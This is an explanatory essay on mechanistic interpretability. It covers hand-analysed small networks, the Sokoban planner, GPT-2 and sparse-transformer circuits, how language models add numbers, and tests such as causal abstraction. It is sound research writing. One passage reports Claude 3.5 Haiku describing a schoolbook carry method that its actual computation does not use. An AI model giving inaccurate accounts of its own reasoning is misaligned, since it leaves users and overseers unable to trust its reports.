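ARC calls a maximum that ignores one input a leave-one-out maximum. For the list 3, 8, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 8, 5 and 8. The maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then becomes the second-largest number. Neuron 1 combines the four neurons above to compute another leave-one-out maximum, which ignores the input two places before the latest.

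The researchers extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be a copy of this design. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to neurons in the hand-built version. The researchers' formulas are also approximate, with larger errors for more complicated neurons. Small size may be part of the problem, because a network with too few neurons to give each quantity its own has to use the same neurons for several quantities.

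A person could run the 432-parameter network on ten numbers by hand, with about 2,600 multiplications and nearly as many additions. At ten seconds per operation, this would take about 14 hours. The person would then have the network's answer but still not know why the network is usually right.

### Partial solutions

Readers of the AlgZoo post soon tried to explain the large network. One fitted a formula to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the signals entering these neurons, but the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce it and didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

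Martin Keane looked at the network as a whole and found that almost every ablation hurt accuracy badly, so he could ignore few neurons. When he set all but the two largest inputs to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause the mistakes. On his account, the hidden state moves along a spiral from step to step. Its angle around the spiral records when an input arrived, and the output weights turn this angle into a position. A second signal, about a quarter as large, helps select between the positions of the largest and second-largest numbers.

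A reader can picture this beginning of an algorithm, but it is harder to turn into a short program. The network behaves very differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Once Keane knew which neurons were on at each step, he could combine the remaining steps into a single matrix, but he needed a different matrix for each pair of positions. Ten positions give 90 such pairs. Written out in full, their 16-by-16 matrices contain 23,040 numbers, over fifty times as many as the network has parameters. Keane described his account as lengthy, with "a fair amount of hand waving", and it didn't include an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from the weights.

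ARC has since made progress on a different kind of network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights without running it, by tracking an approximate distribution of the signals from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. In 2026 ARC also announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on these estimates.

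The method depends on random weights, though, because they keep the network's signals close to a bell curve. Training adds structure that breaks this assumption, and that structure is what anyone looking for an algorithm wants to find. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a mid-2026 essay, an ARC researcher writes that nobody there fully understands a single non-trivial problem of this type.

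### Is ARC's standard too strict?

ARC's standard is already looser than mathematical proof. A proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between a network's parts, including interactions irrelevant to its behaviour. Shorter proofs about a small transformer that finds the largest number in a list gave weaker guarantees for this reason. A mechanistic estimate can assume that the parts don't interact in any special way until someone points out that they do, just as one might assume that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros.

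Even so, the standard is hard to meet for small networks, because sampling estimates their accuracy so well. A computer needs only about 50 million operations to run the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random lists, and the resulting estimate is typically off by only about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation could be correct and useful without predicting the accuracy this precisely. For example, a reader learns something true about five neurons from the leave-one-out maxima, whether or not anyone can calculate the 95.3% accuracy from them.

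ARC asks for more because it wants to estimate how often a network will do something dangerous that may never appear in a sample, and a roughly correct description could leave out exactly those cases. The standard seems reasonable for that purpose, although the concept behind it is still vague. In the same essay, a researcher at ARC admits that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

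The standard is too strict as a test of whether someone has stated a network's algorithm. But the published accounts of the 432-parameter network don't meet a weaker standard either. They don't give a list of steps that covers all 16 neurons and that a reader could follow from the ten inputs to the answer.

Meeting ARC's standard wouldn't necessarily produce such a list either. The analysis of the 10-parameter network consisted mostly of checking one wedge after another, and ARC wants software to do this kind of work for larger networks. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". A program could estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network very well from its weights without producing anything a person could read as an explanation.

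## What has been recovered from networks with millions of parameters?

A network's size is a poor guide to how readable it is. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has 1.29 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the 432-parameter network that ARC's researchers couldn't fully explain, yet researchers know far more about the steps it follows. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced a planning procedure in the Sokoban network's weights. The network marks possible paths for the boxes on a map of the level, extends them from both ends and drops those that lead nowhere. The paper appeared at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

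### Moves stored on a map

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. The training levels had four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid, including the outer walls. The network earned points for putting boxes on targets and lost a little with every step. Nobody gave it the rules of the game or a search procedure. After two billion steps of training, it solved 99% of ordinary levels, 77% of medium ones and 43% of hard ones.

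The network is recurrent. It is also convolutional, which means it applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square of the level. Most kernels cover a square and its eight neighbours. The hidden state has 96 channels, each a map of the level with one number per square. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already used a simple formula to read the boxes' future moves from the hidden state, up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no mechanism for comparing plans, and concluded with low confidence that the network didn't search. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, read plans out of the same kind of network and saw a strong resemblance between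 its planning and a search that works from both ends at once. Neither team had traced the steps in the weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues first inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 as path channels, which store planned moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong mark on a square means that a box on that square is due to move right. Twenty of the path channels cover the boxes, ten cover the player and 29 mix several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight show where things such as targets are, eight hold the player's next move, and 21 have no label.

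The network has short-term channels for roughly the next ten moves and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps away. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the second box's move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, and then appears in a short-term one.

### How paths grow and die

Suppose a box is in column 2 of an open row and its target is in column 6. The box has to move right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In a simplified account, the network first marks column 2, because a box is there, and column 5, because the target is next to it. Its kernels then copy each mark one square forwards and one square backwards. This fills in columns 3 and 4 and joins the two halves of the path.

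Other kernels copy a mark into the channel for a different direction, which adds a turn. Their weights are smaller, so paths mostly run straight until something blocks them. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers that stop paths from continuing past them.

The kernels also carry negative numbers along a path, which suppresses bad branches. On one large level, a path growing backwards from the target went straight through a junction, then turned and hit a wall. The negative number at the wall spread back along the path and weakened that branch, and the other branch at the junction replaced it. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

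If two branches leading from the same square both look good, the short-term channels for the two directions subtract from each other, so the one that is slightly stronger soon suppresses the other completely. On a level with two equally good routes, only one was still active after a few moves. When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

A mark therefore records both a move and how promising the path is. That may be why the 2024 team found no separate measure of a plan's value.

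The marks don't record how long a path is, so short paths should win only because their halves connect sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting two unfinished paths of 13 and 7 steps, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one.

### The planner in ten lines

Put together, the account looks like this:

```
1.  mark short path segments at the boxes, the targets and the player
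2.  repeat:
3.      extend each segment one square straight on, at both ends
4.      extend it into a turn, but more weakly
5.      subtract strength at walls and targets
6.      spread negative strength along the segment
7.      at each square, let the strongest direction suppress the others
8.  choose which box to push next
9.  join the player's route to that box's path
10. move in the direction marked on the player's square
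```

The evidence for these lines is uneven:

| Lines | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Weights that detect boxes, targets and the player a few squares away |
| 3, 4 | Average weights of the kernels; strengthening the kernels lets paths grow longer |
| 5 | Negative signals at a box and a target on an example level |
| 6 | Making negative numbers positive stopped the fading in 85% of long-term and 49% of short-term cases |
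| 7 | Average weights; setting them to zero on a specially built level |
| 8 | None |
| 9 | Weights that copy box paths into the player's channels and extend them |
| 10 | Editing the next-move channels changed the move as intended about 99% of the time |

Lines 3 and 4 have good support because they helped the researchers repair a failure. Marks fade as a path gets longer, and the network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25. The tidy patterns in the kernels are averages, though. Many individual kernels for moving boxes down follow the pattern, but most don't.

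Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and similar average kernels. By October 2026, a study of AI research agents, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), had also turned findings about such planners into a checklist, which includes the finding that paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

Line 8 is a gap because nobody can say how the network decides when to switch between boxes. The player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. A small change to an obstacle can also change which path the network chooses, for no apparent reason.

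The 21 unlabelled channels, 22% of the total, may be involved, since they seem to matter more on difficult levels. To test how much the plan depends on each group of channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the group had carried over from earlier moves. Erasing it from the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 58%, and erasing it from the other 37 cut the share by 11%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels cut the share by 41%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, and most of the plan is in the channels labelled as path channels.

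A person could follow the ten lines on squared paper and see why they find a path. But the lines don't give the strength of each mark, so when two paths compete, the reader can't tell which one the network would choose. To recover those strengths, the reader would have to go back to the kernels. The network applies them at 100 squares, nine layers deep, so a single move takes around 200 million operations, or more than 60 years by hand at ten seconds each. GPT-2 small, which has about a hundred times as many parameters, uses a similar number of operations for one token. Taufeeque and colleagues call their result a partial reverse-engineering, and they don't report how often a program written from it matches the network.

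### A circuit and a program

Still, the Sokoban account is based on weights that the network uses on every level. Explanations of language models usually cover much less, describing only a circuit (the parts and connections that account for one behaviour).

The classic example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. Some of the heads copy names to the end of the sentence, and others suppress the name of the person who is already doing the giving. As a procedure,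 this amounts to:

```
collect the names in the sentence
suppress the name that occurs twice
output the name that is left
```

Anyone can carry out these three lines, but they only work for sentences with two names, one of which is repeated. If three people go to the store, or if Sue gives the drink, the lines don't determine an answer, while GPT-2 still produces a next word. The rule doesn't fully describe the model on the original pattern either. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of such prompts right. The rule gets all of them right, so it can agree with the model on only about 80% of them. Wang and colleagues' tests supported their circuit but also pointed to gaps in it.

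A circuit identifies which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, often on a single template, whereas a program gives a result for every input it accepts. Turning a circuit into a program requires finding the rule that each part follows and checking whether it still holds outside the template. Huang and colleagues extracted a copying program that gives a rule for any sequence without repeated tokens, but their network had learned only to copy.

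### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the rules easier to find by changing how the network learns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and, at each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

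They wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each task while everything else stayed fixed at its average. In one task, the network has to close a string in Python. If the string opened with `("` it must end with `")`, and if it opened with `('` it must end with `')`. The whole circuit has 12 nodes, such as single neurons and attention channels, and nine connections:

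```
for each token so far:
    quote ← positive if the token is (" or ('
    kind ← positive if the token is (", negative if it is ('
result ← average of kind, weighted by softmax(quote)
output ") if result is positive, ') if it is negative
```

Two neurons in the first MLP compute "quote" and "kind". A later attention head uses "quote" as its key and "kind" as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so the attention scores depend only on which tokens open a string. If the opening token scores 4 and three later tokens score 0, the softmax gives the opening token a weight of 0.95. If "kind" is 1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, the result is 0.95 or −0.95, and its sign determines the answer.

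These five lines are easy to understand and carry out, and there is good evidence that the network follows them on this task. The researchers checked their descriptions of the parts by changing the parts' activity. Removing the circuits from otherwise intact models also did severe damage across the tasks. But the five lines only choose between two endings and don't determine when a string should end. This task uses nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's main parts and the rest of the network, and some of the parts respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

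Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all tokens so far, and checks whether the average passes a threshold. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 in 20 tokens but only 0.025 in 80, which is less than the 0.05 that a single bracket gives in 20. The circuit should therefore misclassify long nested lists as flat. The complete network did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability, and a correct prediction about the complete network is better evidence than a pruned circuit's good score. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids the problem by comparing the brackets' share with that of the start marker.

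### What sparsity costs

On average, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. Making a model of a given size sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting text. A sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable models.

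People still have to do much of the interpretation. The researchers chose three of the 20 tasks because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting the circuit for each.

Craven's objection to special-purpose networks applies here too. Gao and colleagues began to answer it by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its internal activity into that of an existing dense model and back. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and edited the sparse model's "kind" signal to resemble the signal for a single quotation mark. When they translated this edit through the bridge, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose sharply. The result suggests that the two models store the same information in corresponding places, but it doesn't show that the dense model follows the same five lines.

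A February 2026 blog post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, questions the pruning method. Its author reproduced the main results on new tasks but found that pruning could also produce a circuit that did well on a nonsense task. Parts of a pruned circuit sometimes played different roles than they had in the full model, and circuits could behave very differently from the model on slightly unfamiliar inputs. These findings weaken the 16-fold comparison, which relies on the circuits that pruning finds. They matter less for the quotation mark and bracket circuits, for which Gao and colleagues had other evidence. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, the stricter test that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used on Casper's transformer.

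*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. This helps readers understand the parts, but a list of explained weights doesn't give the order of the steps or show which weights matter for a given input.

The number of circuits could also become a problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examined cases where Qwen-3 language models with up to 14 billion parameters settle on a later word and choose earlier words to fit it. The successful circuits often had a similar layout, but the models didn't use the same circuit for every planning task. They had learned to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks. The Sokoban network can reuse the same few kernels on every level, whereas a program for one of these language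 models would have to include many circuits and specify when each one applies.

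## Do large language models add numbers by a procedure one can state?

Addition is a useful test of whether even one of a language model's skills can be written as a program. A model given "36+59=" can produce "95" as its next token without writing out any steps, so it must compute the whole sum in one forward pass. In 2024 and 2025, three teams examined how models released from 2021 to 2024 do this. One team described a bag of heuristics, another a helix, and the third a pair of parallel paths, which sound as if they were accounts of different skills.

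### Thousands of small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which have 6 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token. To find which parts of a model mattered, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem.

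In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition. Three of them, which the model also uses for the other operations, copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLPs in the second half of the network then compute the answer at that position, mostly using about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers.

Each of these 3,200 neurons responds to a fairly simple pattern. One responds to sums around 250 and raises the scores of the answers 250 to 259. Another responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place and raises the scores of answers such as 163 and 164. Some respond to the inputs separately, such as a neuron that responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Software matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule of this kind, but a rule only had to agree with the neuron on just over 60% of the relevant problems to count as a match.

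Many neurons each raise the scores of some candidate answers. No single neuron determines the result, but the right answer usually gets the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and place it between a robust algorithm and memorised sums.

Ablations support the idea. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Removing neurons chosen for each problem lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it much less.

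The rules don't explain how an important part of the addition is done, though. A neuron that responds to "sums around 250" must already do some addition or receive the result of some.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first studied how models store numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B scored 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B scored 98.0%.

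A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activity showed that the model places numbers on several circles at once, mainly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, numbers that differ by a multiple of ten, such as 6, 36 and 96, share a position. The activity also contained a straight line along which numbers increase steadily. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this arrangement a generalised helix.

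Adding angles on these circles gives the following for 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The line can then distinguish 95 from 195, but it isn't precise enough to give the exact sum by itself. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers using only GPT-J's line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

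They also checked that the model uses the helix. When they replaced the stored activity for a number with the nearest fitted helix, the right answer's score recovered about 86% as much as it did with the real activity. Removing the helix did about as much harm as removing all the activity stored at that point.

For GPT-J, they propose four steps:

```
1. place a and b on the helix, each at its own token
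2. copy both to the last token          (heads, mostly in layers 9–14)
3. turn them into the point for a + b   (mainly MLPs, layers 14–18)
4. raise the scores of matching answers (mainly MLPs, layers 19–27)
```

Step 3 is the addition, and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't determine how the network does it. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric formulas of the Clock algorithm for modular addition, a step that Nanda and colleagues hadn't fully traced even in a one-layer network. Formulas based on the helix recovered about 75% of the performance of GPT-J's most important neurons. The helix for the sum fitted less well in Llama3.1-8B, which suggests that this model also uses other methods.

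About 74% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Forgotten carries don't seem to explain this, because answers that were 10 too low were no more likely to involve a carry than other mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the errors arise in step 4, which makes sense because numbers that differ by 10 have the same position on three of the four circles.

### Two paths for 36 + 59

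Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced the model's MLPs with a trained substitute that uses 30 million "features", units that are mostly inactive and often easier to label than neurons. They then traced which features influenced which others on a single prompt.

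One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". A parallel path looks only at the last digits and uses a memorised entry for 6 + 9 to conclude that the sum ends in 5. In simplified form:

```
rough ← approximate value of a + b
last ← the last digit of the sum, looked up from the last digits of a and b
answer ← the number ending in last that is closest to rough
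```

The rough value is 92 and the last digit is 5, so the answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. There is no separate carry step because the rough value already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

These lines always give the right answer if the estimate is off by less than 5. A person who rounds both numbers to the nearest ten gets 100, which is equally close to 95 and 105. Rounding to the nearest five gives 35 + 60 = 95 and always works, because it changes each number by at most 2. Adding this rounding rule makes the first line executable and turns the account into a quick, reliable procedure, but there is no evidence that Haiku follows the rule.

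The evidence for the two paths is better. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9. The estimate of the sum's size stayed the same while the last digit changed. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the simple account doesn't predict the result of every intervention.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared, which meant adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The model evidently reuses this step in other contexts, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised the answer to 36 + 59.

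Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement features reproduce the model imperfectly, and the paper's examples are cases where the method worked. For this sum, they explain how the model combines the estimate with the last digit, but they give no general formula for the estimate.

### Asking the model for its method

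After Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The trace of this longer exchange contained the same features as before for the inputs, the lookup and the sum.

The reply describes the schoolbook method, which is easy to understand and carry out and gives the right answer, but this is not the method the researchers found in the network. The reply is close on one step, since the model does look up the last digit of 6 + 9, but nothing in the researchers' account corresponds to the carry it reports.

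Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but training shapes the circuits that produce the sums separately. The model can therefore explain a human method without having access to its own.

A model's description of its own algorithm is therefore a hypothesis, and needs the same tests as a hypothesis from any other source. The exchange with Haiku is a single example from a model released in 2024, so it doesn't show that such descriptions are always wrong. Haiku also gave its explanation after answering. If a model instead writes out a carry before answering, the written digits become input to later forward passes and can affect the result.

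### Where the accounts agree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when one compares what each account contains for 36 + 59:

| Property of the sum | Bag of heuristics | Helix | Two paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit is 5 | neurons for a digit pattern | position on the circle with period 10 | entry for 6 + 9 |
| Size is roughly 95 | neurons for a range of sums | line and circle with period 100 | feature for sums near 92 |

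The helix describes how the model stores numbers, the heuristics describe what individual neurons respond to, and the two paths describe how information moves through the network on one prompt. In all three, partial answers together determine the sum. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, makes the same point about addition circuits, whose parallel computations are ambiguous on their own.

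Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the neurons to the circles directly. They found that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, are important for addition. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero instead reduced it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 5 responds in a pattern that repeats every five numbers, and its output moves the activity around the circle with period 5. Such a neuron could be described as a remainder rule in the bag of heuristics and as part of a circle in the helix account. The outputs of the neurons in a group add up to a vector that points to the right position, so no single neuron has to determine that position.

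The same neurons help with dates. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the relevant activity from this problem to an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114.

This partly fills the gap in step 3 of the helix account. Llama's neurons can multiply two signals, and for the questions about dates, each signal carries one of the two numbers in about 17 of the 28 neurons. For ordinary sums, both signals mix both numbers in all 28, and nobody has reduced what these neurons do to a short formula. The tests also left the other layers intact, so the 28 neurons don't perform the whole addition by themselves. To change an answer by moving the activity around the circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator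 Inside a Neural Network*, the company's summary of the study, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

Nikankin and colleagues argue that circles are only part of a more varied mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard the Clock as the core of the mechanism, though they allow that models may combine it with other methods. A neuron for sums around 250 gives some support to Nikankin and colleagues' view, because 150, 250 and 350 have the same position on all four circles and the helix would need its linear component to distinguish them.

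The two studies also tested different problems. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right in the helix study but 23% in the heuristics study, which used numbers up to 300 and a prompt without instructions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J seems to store three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so their helix account may not extend to most of the sums in the heuristics study.

### Writing the heuristics as a program

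A bag of heuristics can be written as a voting procedure:

```
for each neuron in the list:
    if its pattern fits a and b:
        add its contribution to the score of each answer it favours
answer ← the candidate with the highest score
```

A person checking 3,200 patterns at ten seconds each would need about nine hours, plus time to add up the scores. That is far less than the roughly 5,000 years per token needed to run Llama3-8B's forward pass by hand, but the list of patterns isn't yet a usable method. To check whether "the sum is around 250", a person must first estimate the sum. The labels alone don't determine the answer, so the list also needs numbers for how strongly each neuron responds and how much it favours each candidate.

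Nikankin and colleagues' ablations show that the neurons matter. They don't show that a program made from the labels would give the same answers as the network. (Whether such a pile of rules would count as an algorithm is a separate question.)

The two-path procedure is much better for a human reader, but it can add more accurately than the model it describes. Like the three-line rule for GPT-2's indirect objects, it can match a model's answer only when that answer is correct. In the heuristics study, Llama3-8B got 97% of the additions right and GPT-J got 23%.

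### Carrying in newer models

The older models read a number such as 226 as one token, so adding column by column has little advantage for them. Qwen3-4B, a language model from 2025, reads and writes each digit as a separate token. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave it 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers.

The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down:

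```
column ← sum of the digits in the current column
pressure ← (next column's sum)/10 + (following column's sum)/100 + ...
carry ← pressure rounded down
output the last digit of column + carry
```

In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column sums to 5. The tens sum to 14 and the ones to 11, so the pressure is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The first digit is therefore 6, which matches the total, 651. A person can follow these lines easily, and they always work with exact numbers.

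The network's estimate is noisy, which explains many of its mistakes. With the amount of noise that Wen and colleagues inferred, an error is practically impossible when the true value is 1.51, but at 0.98 the model has about a one-in-three chance of carrying 1 when it should carry nothing. Its errors were concentrated near whole numbers, as this account predicts, and the predicted curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

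Wen and colleagues also shifted the network's activity toward a higher or lower carry. The output digit changed accordingly, and a smaller shift was enough when the estimate was already close to a whole number. This is better evidence than the curve alone, but the researchers worked mostly with the last layer and used small trained classifiers to read the column sum and the carry. They didn't identify the heads and neurons that compute either quantity, so there is better support for the four lines as a description of what information the network has than of how it gets that information.

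The way numbers are formatted may determine which procedure a model learns. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication developed an explicit carry when there was a space before each digit of the answer. It attributes the lack of a carry algorithm in large models to training data that never required systematic carrying. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, the way the text is split into tokens determines whether the circles appear.

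## How does one test that a stated algorithm is the network's own?

The procedures "double the number, then add two" and "add one, then double the result" give the same output for every number. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, uses this pair to ask what it means for a network to follow one procedure and not the other. The two differ only in their intermediate values. Given a 3, the procedure 2x + 2 produces 6 and then 8, while 2(x + 1) produces 4 and then 8.

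Comparing outputs is the weakest test because it ignores the steps between input and output. A mismatch can rule a description out, and agreement on the network's mistakes is some evidence for it, since many procedures give the right answers but few make the same errors. Still, a high match accuracy is little evidence that the network follows the described steps. Casper's rule would easily have met the 90% threshold that Huang and colleagues used, yet his transformer doesn't seem to follow it.

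Researchers can check for an algorithm's intermediate values with a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity, such as x + 1, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

### Swapping internal values

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) copy information from one run of a network into another to test whether the network uses it. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher suspects that it stores x + y at some location and then adds z. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, and copies the activity at that location into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the researcher is right, the output of the second run changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

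That swap alone would be a poor test, because the network would also output 12 if the location stored y + z (1 + 5 + 6) or x + z (2 + 4 + 6). Copying from a run on 4, 6 and 9 would instead give 13 if the location stored x + y, 16 if it stored y + z, and 15 if it stored x + z. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network's output to match the algorithm's after the swap for every pair of inputs, which means a million pairs if each number is a single digit. They also require a match for the location that stores z. An algorithm that passes is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

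For real networks, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues tried the method on BERT, an early transformer language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not". A known tree-shaped algorithm gives the right labels by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. BERT got 88% of the test examples right.

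They took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and looked for the largest group within which every swap had the result the algorithm predicted. For almost every step in the tree, they found a location in BERT where this held for a sizeable group, though not for all the examples. Each test covered only one step, so the results support the individual steps better than the whole procedure. Swapping was much more selective than probing. Probes found the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location examined, but only a few locations passed the swapping test.

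A failed search is harder to interpret because the researcher has to guess which algorithm and which locations to try. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that wrong guesses can miss real structure.

Swapping intermediate values between runs can't show whether a network computes 2x + 2 or 2(x + 1). Copying the middle value from a run on 3 into a run on 1 gives 8 under both, as 6 + 2 or as 2 · 4. Adding 1 to the stored value can distinguish them if the network stores 2x or x + 1 directly, because the output should rise by 1 in the first case and by 2 in the second. If the network stores 0.7x − 0.3 instead, someone has to decide which of the two values that stands for.

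### Causal scrubbing

An explanation also implies that some changes should not affect the output. If a location carries only x + y, then replacing its activity in a run on 1, 2 and 3 with its activity from a run on 0, 3 and 8 should leave the output at 6, since x + y is 3 in both runs. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test based on this idea, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used that test on Casper's transformer.

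Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, intend causal scrubbing to cover the information at every part of a model and how the parts combine it, which makes it more demanding than ablating one head at a time. But an explanation in which every detail of the network is important permits no replacements, so it passes automatically. A good score is therefore weak evidence unless the explanation also treats much of the network as unimportant.

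Swapping and scrubbing are close relatives. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe both, along with several other methods, within one theory of causal abstraction.

### Proofs built on an explanation

Someone who understands why a network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea as a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

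The explanation is short:

```
give each number t in the list a weight of about 3.4 to the power t
divide the weights by their total to get shares
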